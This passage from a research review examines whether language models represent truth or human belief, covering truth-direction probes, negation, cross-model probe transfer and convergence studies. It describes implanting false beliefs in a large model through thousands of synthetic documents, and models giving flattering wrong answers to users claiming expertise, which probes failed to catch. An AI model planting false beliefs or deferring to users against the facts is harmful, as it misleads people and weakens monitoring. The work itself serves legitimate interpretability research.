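Compression is a reasonable explanation for these results, but it is less well supported than the results themselves, and the experiments don't establish it as the cause. The first version reported that the preference for correct answers rose from 47% to 88% as the number of competing false rules grew from one to ten. But splitting the errors among more rules makes each wrong answer rarer, which alone raises the pairwise score. The revised version withdraws the claim that the preference increases with how hard the errors are to compress. Across nine types of training text, the correlation between compressibility and preference was 0.67, which wasn't statistically significant.

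### Learning which writers to trust

A model could learn which writers are usually right on topics where the answer is clear, then give those writers more weight on topics where most writers are wrong. This may be the most promising way for a model trained on human text to become more accurate than majority opinion.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed an early version of the idea, the persona hypothesis, in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. Under this hypothesis, models group writers into types, some more truthful than others, and infer which type is writing from clues in the context, which might include a formal style or agreement with known facts.

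They tested this on Alpaca, an early chatbot, using questions that invite common misconceptions. Before Alpaca had written any of its answer, a probe could predict better than chance whether the answer would be truthful. Training Alpaca on truthful answers raised the share of truthful answers it gave to unrelated questions from 32% to 58%, as judged by people, while training it on untruthful answers lowered the share to 7%. Training it on ordinary trivia questions brought no improvement.

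This suggests that Alpaca already had some general distinction that training could switch on or off. The distinction may have been crude, since many of the questions rest on a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. On a second set of misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

In a second experiment, several agents wrote equations in an invented arithmetic where each operator had a true and a false meaning. When some agents were reliable about every operator, the model predicted that a reliable agent would also be right about an operator that agent had never used in the training data. It predicted that even the most reliable agent would be wrong when each agent was reliable about different operators. A model therefore seems to develop a shared truth feature only if its training text comes from writers whose accuracy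 on one topic predicts their accuracy on others.

In the same experiment, probes could recover both the true answer and the false one from the model's activations, whichever agent was writing. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the model computes both and then outputs the one that fits the agent. If larger models do the same, they could represent both the facts and a mistaken author's beliefs.

Two other experiments found that training can teach models which sources to trust. In *Taken out of context* (2023), models learned to give the more reliable source's answer when two sources conflicted. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) found that models absorbed more new claims from a source if earlier training had shown it to be reliable.

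The source was easy to identify in those experiments, but it is harder to identify in ordinary training text. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that models learn from documents without information about their source, so they have to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. A well-edited falsehood may therefore look reliable.

Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text that agrees with what most experts in a field accept. A model that learned to separate such text perfectly from other text would have a feature for expert opinion, which is what the rival explanation proposes in its strongest form.

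### Which human misconceptions would survive?

Models can most easily overcome mistakes in their training data when the sources err independently. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model, on text by simulated experts writing about invented people and places. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors, the model got more than 80% right when it always gave its most probable answer. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had found the same effect in chess, where a model trained on game records could sometimes outperform every player in them.

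But the model had still learned the errors. When it sampled answers in proportion to their probabilities, instead of always giving the most probable one, its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's. The correct answer had been more common than any particular mistake.

Widely shared misconceptions don't cancel out in this way. Abreu and colleagues show that a model can still do better than its sources if people write more about the subjects they understand. With two writers, the condition is that the more accurate writer on a topic also tends to write more about it. Enzyme chemistry probably meets this condition, because few people write about it without training. Popular psychology may not, because many untrained people write about it.

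Applied to real misconceptions, the experiments suggest roughly the following. These are extrapolations, and nobody has tested them directly.

| Kind of error | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered slips | Many different wrong dates for one battle | The right date is the most common single answer, so the model learns it |
| One popular wrong answer | "We only use 10% of our brain" | The model favours whichever version is more common, or more common among writers it treats as reliable |
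| A connected set of false claims | Matching lessons to pupils' "learning styles" | The model learns to continue both accounts, and frequency and style affect which one it treats as true |
| An error that careful writers share | 48 human chromosomes, the textbook figure until the 1950s | The model treats the error as true |

The learning-styles claim shows why systematic errors are harder to remove than isolated ones. Someone who accepts the claim can write questionnaires, lesson plans and advice for teachers that are all consistent with each other. Learning the whole account helps a model predict such text, even if the model also learns that researchers reject the claim.

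The chromosome error is even harder to correct. A model trained only on textbooks from the 1940s would have found the wrong number in most of them, including the most careful, so neither following the majority nor trusting the best writers would have corrected it. The model would have needed evidence that didn't depend on the accepted figure, like the pollen samples in the medieval battle example.

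### Whether the results carry over to large models

Real facts have many separate effects, as in the closed bridge example, but these artificial worlds contain few such connections. Krestnikov acknowledges that enough connections might make a false account hard to sustain.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) provide the closest test in a large model. They trained Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, to accept false claims one at a time. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents, including news articles and textbook passages, that described a world where the claim was true, and mixed them with the same amount of ordinary web text.

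Training often instilled plausible falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The model generally applied these claims to related tasks and defended them when another model argued against them. In probe tests, its representations of them also resembled those of true statements. So a large model can come to represent a false account much as it represents true ones, at least when the account contradicts little else that the model has learned.

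Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The representations of such claims also remained distinguishable from those of genuine knowledge. This supports the idea that connections to other facts protect a model against falsehoods, although the model had learned the correct physics long before it saw the false documents. A misconception that appears throughout the training text from the beginning might face less resistance.

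The small experiments leave out other factors that could change the results in either direction. Joshi and colleagues made the true and false answers equally easy to compute, but in real text one may be simpler. Ravfogel and colleagues drew false attributes at random, which makes the correct ones unusually easy to pick out. Krestnikov measured which answers models preferred and left the search for truth directions to later work. It is therefore still unknown whether a model trained from the start on two equally regular accounts would form a feature for truth or only a feature that tracks which account the writer accepts.

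## Testing whether different models share a truth feature

In the artificial texts, a truth direction helped small models predict what a writer would say next. Large language models may have formed one for the same reason. But finding a direction that separates true from false statements in one model doesn't show that different models share a truth feature. The model may have separate features for true claims about cities, medicines and arithmetic instead of one general feature. Different models may also have different general features.

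### How to find a truth direction

The simplest method subtracts one average from another. A researcher runs labelled statements through the model, records the activations at the last token (usually the full stop) and computes

w = mean(**h** for true statements) − mean(**h** for false statements)

The score of a new statement is the dot product w·**h**. Researchers usually report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. An AUC near 0 means the direction separates the two groups almost perfectly but gives false statements the higher scores.

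A high AUC on statements like the training examples is easy to get, so the informative tests use other topics and negated statements. For example, a feature that registered only whether two names belong together would sort "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Australia" correctly, but it would get "Paris is not in France" and "Paris is not in Australia" wrong.

In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann showed that some earlier probes failed on negated statements. Later that year, Marks and Tegmark found that directions learned from simple factual statements often worked on other topics and sentence structures. In 2024, Bürger and colleagues used two directions to explain the failure on negated statements. That same year, Junteng Liu and colleagues trained a probe on more than 40 datasets, and it was right about 70% of the time on tasks it had not seen.

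The two-direction explanation needs only a little algebra. Let t_A be the truth direction that a researcher gets from affirmative statements, and t_N the one from negated statements. Half their sum, t_G, is the general part, which is the same with or without "not". Half their difference, t_P, is the part that changes sign. Then t_A = t_G + t_P and t_N = t_G − t_P, so

t_A · t_N = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

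The left side is the average gap in score between true and false negated statements along the affirmative direction. If t_G is longer than t_P, the gap is positive and the direction carries over to negated statements. If t_P is longer, true negated statements score lower on average than false ones.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found a severe case in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. A direction derived from affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts but 0.079 on negated ones. The general part, t_G, reached 0.954 on the negated facts, so the model did contain a direction that worked, but deriving a direction from affirmative statements alone didn't recover it.

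### Capability, layer and task

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that the failures come more from the models than from the probes. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions of those statements. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. However, they counted any AUC above 0.5 as success, which is a lenient standard.

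The choice of layer may account for part of this trend. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate probe at every layer of four models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the probes for simple statements about cities were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. The same probes had an AUC near 0 on the negated versions between layers 4 and 10, and worked well on them only from the middle layers onwards.

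At layer 7, the sign-changing part explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general part about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general part explained more. Bürger and colleagues had found their two directions at layer 12, and Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair reflects a transitional stage of processing. Bao and colleagues also used layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B. When the two parts are equally strong, a probe trained on affirmative statements should perform close to chance on negated ones, so success on four topics out of six at that layer is unsurprising. Some of the less capable models might have done better at a later layer.

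The early layers behave as if they represented only whether two names are associated. This is a reason to distrust any truth direction from a single early layer, even if it works well on affirmative statements.

The task also matters. Poulis and colleagues found that truth became readable early for single facts and for two facts joined by "and". It became readable much later for equations such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", and for statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. Probes generalised much less well once a statement took several steps to check. Instructing the model to judge whether the statement was correct also changed the direction, and could make it generalise better to simple facts.

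### One general feature or several

The tests so far used plain statements of fact. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: statements true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or because they describe behaviour that people generally regard as ethical. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

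The same probes failed almost completely on two kinds of lie, with AUCs of about 0.55. In one, the model had changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a *true* statement went against what the user expected and counted as the lie. A probe that measured only truth would still have separated true from false statements under that prompt, with an AUC close to 0 or 1 depending on which group the researchers labelled as lies. A score near 0.5 means the probe tracked neither the truth of the statements nor the user's expectations.

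Chat training seems to make the first problem worse. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth had an AUC of 0.74 on the flattering answers in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 after chat training.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains, including both kinds of lie, it did well on every domain. They conclude that models have truth directions ranging from general ones to ones specific to a single domain, and that a probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of these.

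The success of the joint probe is weaker evidence for a general feature than it looks, because a single direction can separate true claims from false ones in several subjects even if those subjects share no feature. Suppose a model represents true and false claims about cities as (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), about medicines as (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), and about sums as (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). The three subjects have no feature in common, but the direction (1, 1, 1) gives every true claim a score of 1 and every false one a score of −1.

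Leaving a domain out of the training set exposes the problem. A probe trained only on cities and medicines would learn (1, 1, 0), which scores every claim about sums as 0. If a probe still works on the omitted domain, the domains must share something.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test in *The Confidence Manifold*. They first trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On three other question sets, the average AUC ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 across eight models. They then trained on several datasets and tested on one they had left out. In five instruction-tuned models, the AUC rose to between 0.73 and 0.91, which is good evidence of a shared component. In three versions of GPT-2, it stayed between 0.50 and 0.56. The GPT-2 models were smaller and had no instruction tuning, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of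 tuning.

A model can have information about which answers are correct even when a probe fails to transfer. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on a fourth dataset, HaluEval, while a probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. The information about HaluEval answers lay along a direction almost perpendicular to the one the TruthfulQA probes used.

Comparing the angles of two probes can mislead too. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine between two directions explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred between domains. A weighted version explained 98%:

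cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

Here Σ is the covariance of the test activations, so the formula gives little weight to directions along which the activations hardly vary. The 98% result is less remarkable than it looks, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If the second probe is nearly perfect on that data, any probe whose scores correlate with its scores must also do well. Still, the weighted cosine is better to report than the ordinary cosine, because two directions can have an ordinary cosine near zero and still rank statements in much the same order.

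Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) question whether truth and falsehood lie on one axis. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, they tested 16 models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Some statements concerned invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which no model could have learned to judge. Common probes often confidently classified these statements as true or false. The probes also transferred poorly between the three subjects, and in some settings they did worse than simply asking the model.

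That comparison puts the common probes at a disadvantage, because they give only two answers and the test called for three. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own method learns separate directions for "true", "false" and "neither", and uses every word instead of only the last token. It transferred better, and its "true" and "false" directions were not exact opposites. This shows a real weakness in two-way probes, because a low score may mean either that the model represents a claim as false or only that it has no information about it.

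Probes can judge truth better than the model's own answers on some questions but not others. On TruthfulQA, Cho and colleagues' probes had AUCs of 0.80 to 0.94 in four models, while the probability that each model gave to an answer being true had AUCs of only 0.44 to 0.64. On three standard question sets, the two methods tied in the one model tested. The probes had the advantage on TruthfulQA of training on labelled examples of the same kind, and they may have learned what a misconception in that dataset looks like. But labels can't fully explain the gap, because a search that used no labels reached AUCs of 0.80 and 0.85 in the two larger models.

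For recent instruction-tuned models, the evidence supports a partly general truth feature. It covers plain factual claims on many subjects, and in the middle and later layers it can still distinguish true from false when claims are negated. But the model may not use this feature. When Ying and colleagues pushed activations along directions specific to one domain, the model became more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Pushing along the general direction made the answers slightly worse. If what a state represents depends on what it helps a system do, this result counts against treating the general direction as the model's representation of truth.

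### Moving a probe to another model

Two models may each have a general truth feature, but the features may differ. The direct way to test whether they are the same is to train a probe on one model and use it on the other.

Copying the probe's numbers doesn't work. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers and activations per layer, but Bakker and Louizos (2026) found in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* that probes copied from one to the other performed at chance, because different models' activations don't line up number by number.

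Their solution is to describe each input by its similarity to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. Both models process the same anchors, which were 300 questions in the trivia tests. The description of a new input x is then a list of 300 angles:

r(x) = [θ(x, a₁), θ(x, a₂), …, θ(x, a₃₀₀)]

where θ(x, a) = arccos(**h**(x)·**h**(a) / ‖**h**(x)‖‖**h**(a)‖) is the angle between the model's vectors for x and for the anchor a.

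Suppose the first model's vector for a question is 30° from the first anchor and 60° from the second. If the second model's representations have the same shape, the angles are again 30° and 60°, even if its vectors have more dimensions or are all rotated. A probe that has learned to give high scores to inputs near the first anchor can then score the second model's inputs without any labelled examples from that model. Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers into one long vector before measuring the angles, so they don't have to decide which layers of the two models correspond.

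One study tested six models from 3 to 8 billion parameters. It used each in turn as the target and chose as the source the model whose probe had transferred best among the remaining models. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) tried a different method on six models from 4 to 12 billion parameters. It fitted a rotation between each pair of models on 600 neutral sentences, then used that rotation to carry the truth direction from one model to the other. The same type of map had worked in the Stanford state-swapping experiment.

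| Test | Source | AUC of the target's own probe | AUC of the moved probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | Bakker and Louizos | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| MMLU (academic questions) | Bakker and Louizos | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| TruthfulQA | Bakker and Louizos | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| TruthfulQA | Alpman and Altun | 0.873 | 0.824 |

The losses on science and academic questions were tiny. Bakker and Louizos also moved probes to three models from other developers or generations, including one with 20 billion parameters, and the average AUC across all the trivia tests was between 0.90 and 0.94. Within the Llama family, a probe from a model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.948 on a model with 70 billion, whose own probe scored 0.960. A probe moved from the larger model to the smaller one performed close to chance.

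These results may be weaker evidence of a shared truth feature than they appear. The probe predicts which of the listed options is correct, rather than whether a statement is true, using activations recorded just before the model answers. An accurate model is usually about to choose the correct option, so a probe that detected only the upcoming choice would also do well. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to predict that choice directly, and these transferred almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.983 to 0.999. They also found that probes for the correct option transferred better to models that answered more accurately, as one would expect if the probes partly detect the upcoming choice.

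The TruthfulQA result fits the same suspicion. The largest loss was in Llama-3.2-3B, which answered these questions least accurately. Every probe transferred to it from another model performed near chance. If the average AUC of those probes was 0.5, the average for the other five targets was about 0.78, still well below what a target's own probe usually achieved. Llama-3.2-3B's own probe still performed well, so its activations contained information about which option was correct, but in a form that probes from the other five models couldn't use.

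Alpman and Altun's smaller loss on TruthfulQA suggests that the method of transfer matters. On their own models, the rotation outperformed Bakker and Louizos's anchor angles by 0.158 in median AUC across four tasks, although the two methods were also tested with different kinds of probe. So poor transfer can come from the method as well as from a real difference between models. Transfer was worse on flattery, where the AUC of the simpler probes fell from 0.78 to 0.71. On some of those prompts, nearly all the loss occurred because the two models gave in to different users, so the correct labels differed.

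### A closer fit can transfer a probe less well

Alpman and Altun also tried maps more flexible than a rotation, including small neural networks. On the neutral sentences, these maps predicted the other model's states more accurately, with average cosines of 0.66 to 0.71 compared with 0.60 for the rotation. But they were worse at moving probes, with a median AUC across four tasks of 0.81 to 0.85 compared with 0.88 for the rotation. The rotation was still better at moving probes when the number of sentences rose from 600 to 20,000.

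Their explanation is that the strongest quarter of the directions contained 97% of the variation in the neutral sentences. A flexible map, unlike a rotation, can shrink the weak directions and still fit those sentences very well by preserving the strong ones. But about a fifth of the TruthfulQA probe lay outside the strongest quarter. One of the flexible maps distorted the probe by shrinking the weakest quarter about seven times as much as the strongest.

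This finding shows that two models can match closely on ordinary text even when mapping from one to the other loses the information needed to judge truth. Similarity scores such as CKA would be especially likely to miss this loss, because they mostly reflect the few largest directions. The finding concerns how closely a map fits, so it leaves open whether probes transfer better between models that are more alike.

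The moved direction was also far from identical to the one found from the target model's own examples. The average cosine between the two was 0.28 with 600 sentences and 0.43 with 20,000, compared with typically about 0.02 for two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Part of the gap from 1 comes from noisy estimates and from directions that the neutral sentences don't cover, but after Alpman and Altun corrected for both, the agreement for TruthfulQA was still only 0.37. Two models can therefore share enough for a probe to be useful in both, even when a large part of each model's truth direction is specific to that model.

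The shared part of the truth feature seems to be the simplest part. A plain difference of averages transferred better between models than more elaborate probes, which also used finer patterns in the activations. On TruthfulQA, the most elaborate probe scored 0.85 in its own model and only 0.60 after transfer, while the difference of averages scored 0.87 and 0.82.

### Do models arrange kinds of truth in the same way?

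Vicidomini compared models without transferring anything between them. The comparison used CounterFact, a dataset of facts grouped by relation, such as a person's mother tongue, a product's manufacturer or the continent a place is in. For each of 33 relations, Vicidomini took 60 pairs of sentences that were identical except for the last word, which made one true and the other false, and found the main direction along which the true and false versions differed.

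Each model then has 33 truth directions, and the cosines between each pair form a table of 528 numbers. One of these numbers, for instance, shows how close the truth direction for mother tongues is to the one for continents. As with kernels, tables from two models can be compared even if the models' activations cannot.

Noise lowers the correlation between two tables, so Vicidomini built each model's table four times from different samples and measured how well a model agreed with itself. If these reliabilities are r_A and r_B, the highest correlation one can expect between the models is √(r_A·r_B), and

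corrected agreement = observed correlation / √(r_A·r_B)

With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, the ceiling is about 0.85, so an observed correlation of 0.68 becomes 0.80.

The study covered 14 models from six families, all with about 3 billion parameters or fewer. Agreement was positive for all 91 pairs of models and statistically significant for all but one. Corrected agreement averaged 0.798 and ranged from 0.49 to 0.98. These figures count only the relations on which both models separated true from false reasonably well. Pairs from the same family averaged 0.861, and pairs from different families averaged 0.786.

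One possible cause of the agreement is distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Models with related teachers might inherit the same arrangement. Vicidomini predicted this effect but didn't find it. OLMo-2-1B and TinyLlama-1.1B, both trained from scratch without a teacher, agreed with the other models more than the two distilled Llama models or the distilled Gemma-2-2B did. The agreement could still come from similar training text, which models without a teacher also share.

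The arrangement is more stable than the directions themselves. When Vicidomini removed the full stop from every sentence, the overall truth direction rotated by more than 60°, but the old and new arrangements had a correlation of 0.775.

It is less clear that the arrangement concerns truth. All the sentences were affirmative, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the 14 models, a direction learned from affirmative statements misclassified nearly all negated ones at a similar depth. The models may therefore share an arrangement of features for whether two names belong together. Any model might also give mother tongue, languages spoken and official language similar directions because answers such as "French" and "English" appear in all three.

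Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, also report shared directions, using 300 anchors to compare ten behaviours in five model families. The directions agreed closely among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, with a mean cosine of 0.79, but Gemma's had a mean cosine of only 0.19 with the rest. The direction labelled "factual" separates factual questions from questions about opinions, so a false answer to a factual question would fall on the factual side. A direction's label does not establish what it measures, so an assessor should check the two sets of examples used to define it.

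### Controls to ask for

A wording-only baseline measures how well a simple classifier can predict the labels from the text alone, for instance from which words occur. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against such a floor and against a ceiling, the best score possible from the full input:

share of headroom = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose a truth probe scores 0.80, word counts alone score 0.70, and the maximum is 1. The probe has closed only a third of the gap between the word-count score and the maximum. If word counts had scored 0.50, the same probe score would have closed 60% of the gap. Garg compared the results of four influential probing studies, one of them about truth, with a baseline that used only the text. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text alone largely explained others.

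Several published controls are weaker than this. Cho and colleagues report that answer length alone gives an AUC of 0.54, which rules out length as the explanation but not vocabulary. Bao and colleagues trained their probes on Llama-3.1-8B with random weights and got AUCs of 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. That is good evidence that training creates the direction, but a random network may pass little usable information about the wording to the last token.

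Vicidomini's control can't rule out wording as the source of the 33 directions' arrangement. The directions were all identical at the input layer, before the model had processed anything, and Vicidomini takes this as proof that the arrangement doesn't come from wording. But the activations were taken at the full stop that ended every sentence, so the input there was always the same and the directions would have been identical whatever the wording. A proper baseline would build the 33 directions from word counts and check whether their arrangement also matches the models'.

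Held-out topics should be absent from training, as in Cho and colleagues' test, and a study of several models should also leave them out of the anchors. Alpman and Altun got their best TruthfulQA transfer, 0.857, when they fitted the rotation on unlabelled text in the same format as the test, and they note that the matching format contributed to this result.

Tests between models should include negated statements, as should tests within a single model. The most useful experiment would take a direction learned from affirmative statements in one model, transfer it to another model, and test it there on negated statements. If the two models share only a feature that tracks which names belong together, the transferred direction should fail in the same way as the original.

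The last control is to check that each model knows the facts. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that the labels in these datasets come from human knowledge, and a model may never have learned that Bissau isn't in Congo. Vicidomini asked 14 models to complete 200 statements from CounterFact, and they gave the right answer for only 26% to 42%. This underestimates what they know, since a model may continue a sentence in some other correct way, but many facts remain on which a truth direction has nothing to detect. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the main direction had an AUC of 0.938 on 45 common facts that the model could complete, compared with 0.792 on CounterFact.

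However, a test restricted to facts the model knows can't show whether a feature follows the truth or the model's answer, because the two coincide on those facts. Researchers need known facts to establish that a feature exists, and then need questions the model answers wrongly to find out which one it follows.

### Where truth and belief coincide

A shared direction could pass all of these controls and still represent what people believe rather than what is true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad took their true statements from a geographical database, a medical one and a dictionary. Most other datasets consist of facts about capitals, chemical symbols and inventors. On nearly all of these items, informed people believe the truth. A human-belief feature would generalise across topics, because people have beliefs about all of them. Under the rival explanation, it would also work on negated statements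 and be shared between models.

Ying and colleagues compared five kinds of truth, and one of their true statements, "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", describes something that never happened. If a direction groups this statement with "Water boils at 100°C at sea level", then "agreement with an accepted account" describes the direction at least as well as "truth" does. The Frodo statement could be short for "In the story, Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which is true. The ethical statements are harder to explain this way, because their labels record what people generally regard as acceptable.

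TruthfulQA comes closest to separating truth from popular belief, because its questions invite popular mistakes. In Bakker and Louizos's trivia tests, transfer between models was weakest on TruthfulQA. This could be because models share a feature for belief more fully than a feature for truth, but the poor accuracy of one target model is a simpler explanation for much of the loss. Better transfer wouldn't have shown that models share a truth feature, because TruthfulQA's correct answers are supported by published sources, and a feature for expert opinion would also mark them as true.

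## Checking whether shared training data explains the agreement

Two models that agree on a claim may both have captured a fact, or they may have learned from the same writers. It is hard to tell which with large language models because their training text overlaps so much. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) notes that Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo were all trained on web crawls, code, books and Wikipedia, and treats how to separate shared data from shared structure in the world as an open question. According to *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026), most studies of convergence have used very similar data, mainly images and text that come from people.

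Researchers can test whether shared training data explains the agreement by changing the data and checking whether models still converge. They can also study the questions that models get wrong, because the truth can't explain why several models give the same false answer.

### Molecules and materials

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, most of which learned from chemical or biological data instead of prose. Some take the positions of atoms as input. Others take a string encoding a molecule's structure, such as "CCO" for ethanol, or a protein's amino acid sequence. The team gave the models the same structures and measured how similar their representations were, mainly with a version of CKA restricted to near neighbours.

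Models that read strings matched models that read atomic positions more closely than any language model matched a vision model in Huh and colleagues' experiments. Among models that predict the energy of a material, those with smaller errors also had representations closer to those of UMA Medium, the most accurate model. Convergence on physical reality would produce this pattern. Human writing is an unlikely cause, since these energy models learned from atomic structures. However, the 59 models include three general language models, each counted three times with different prompts.

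Training data still had a large influence. On familiar materials, models trained on the same dataset with different architectures resembled each other more than models with the same architecture trained on different datasets. One model of small molecules, MACE-OFF, predicted energies well but matched the other accurate models poorly. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest it found a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules.

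Shared data could also explain part of the trend for more accurate models to resemble UMA more closely. UMA was trained on OMat24, the dataset that the test materials came from. Other models trained on OMat24 had an advantage in accuracy and were also more likely to resemble UMA. But the trend also appeared within model families, for instance among models that had the same training data and differed in size, so shared data probably doesn't explain all of it.

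Models can have similar representations because they lack the same information, so similarity is not always a sign of quality. When the team tested large molecules unlike the materials most models had learned from, nearly all the models made poor predictions, yet this shared gap made their representations more alike overall. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports a comparable pattern in language models, whose representations converged most on hard problems where their reasoning failed.

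The energy models could agree perfectly and still be wrong. They are trained on energies from density functional theory, a standard but approximate way of calculating how electrons behave. Models that reproduced these calculations exactly would also reproduce the method's errors, much as the ten documents about the medieval battle repeat the chronicle's mistake.

### Galaxies

In astronomy, researchers can check models against physical quantities estimated without them. *THE PLATONIC UNIVERSE* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven families of models on galaxies, only two of which had been trained mainly on astronomical data. It used linear probes to read three properties from each model's activations: the galaxy's redshift (which indicates its distance), the mass of its stars, and how fast it forms new stars relative to that mass. The readings were generally more accurate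 for larger models, with a rank correlation between size and accuracy of 0.51 for images from the James Webb Space Telescope and 0.59 for images from a ground-based telescope.

The team then measured how many neighbours the models shared, correcting for chance. Within a family, pairs of models that captured more physics shared more neighbours, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.72 in three surveys. CKA showed no such trend. For images of galaxies, models that captured more physics also found more of the same neighbours that another model found for the galaxies' spectra. Spectra record how much light arrives at each wavelength, and on the surface they have almost nothing in common with images.

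In a further test, Borrell and colleagues took 21 pairs of models and removed the directions that encode the three properties. Similarity fell in every pair, but removing random directions didn't lower it. This is better evidence than a rising similarity score alone, because it connects what the models share to known properties of the galaxies.

Similarity rose with model size in 60 of 96 comparisons, but in only 9 of 27 within the DINOv3 family. Larger DINOv3 models were more similar to their large teacher model and less similar to the other families. Borrell and colleagues therefore left DINOv3 out of their later tests, so the correlations above describe the remaining families. PaliGemma, which joins a vision module to a language model, was another exception. Its larger versions had a bigger language model but the same vision module, and they didn't capture more physics.

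### Photographs of everyday objects

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, asked which properties vision models agree on. They ran 22,248 pictures of objects through 162 models and summarised each model's similarities between the pictures in 50 dimensions. One dimension might have high values for food, for example, and another for animals. They scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other models, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

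The scores ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. Repeated runs on one model typically agreed at 0.84, so the most widely shared dimensions reached about 64% of a realistic maximum. Human raters saw no clear pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared ones, which mostly grouped pictures by object or concept. Neither architecture nor the choice of training data reliably affected the scores.

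*universal dimensions of visual representation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an earlier study of this kind as among the strongest evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The work by Mahner and colleagues supports part of that view, since very different models did form some of the same categories. But it didn't find that this shared structure grows with capability, as scores had almost no correlation with model size (0.08) or accuracy (−0.04). The dimensions specific to one model also contributed as much to its pattern of similarities as the shared ones did.

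The comparisons of training data were also fairly narrow. Seven models that differed only in training data had similar scores, but all seven had learned from large collections of captioned pictures from the web. In a separate comparison, a model trained only on faces scored 0.056, while models trained on varied objects scored about 0.10. People decide what to photograph, and for many datasets they also supply the categories. Mahner and colleagues examined nine models that had been given extra training to match human judgements of similarity, and found that eight had become more universal. That would happen whether the shared dimensions were natural categories that people also use or only human categories.

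### Why models of things leave truth open

These results make it hard to argue that convergence always comes from human text. The galaxy evidence is especially hard to explain that way, because spectra and images of the same galaxy share little besides their source.

However, most of these models never process sentences, so they have no feature for whether a sentence is true. A vision model may represent a galaxy's mass, but nobody can give it the false statement that the mass is ten times higher. The rival explanation is about language models, which would have a reason to represent human belief even if every model of galaxies converged perfectly on the physics. Convergence among models of things like galaxies is therefore about equally likely under the rival explanation and the truth explanation, so it provides little evidence for either over the other.

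### Language models with separate training text

A more relevant experiment would use language models whose training text doesn't overlap, and models trained on different languages come close to this. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) studied small models, each trained on a single language. An audit found at most 0.1% English in the non-English training text. The team gave each pair of models the same sentences in translation and used CKA to measure the similarity between their last layers. Across 36 pairs of languages, the average on one standard set of translations was 0.78, compared with 0.17 when each sentence was paired with a random one. The similarity grew as the training text increased from 5 to 1,000 megabytes.

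The similarity also depended on the languages. English and German scored 0.82, while Chinese and Arabic scored 0.64. Distance in grammar correlated more strongly with the score (−0.64) than the quality of the models did (−0.43). Some of the similarity therefore seems to reflect the structure of the languages, as *A theory of platonic representations in language models* would lead us to expect.

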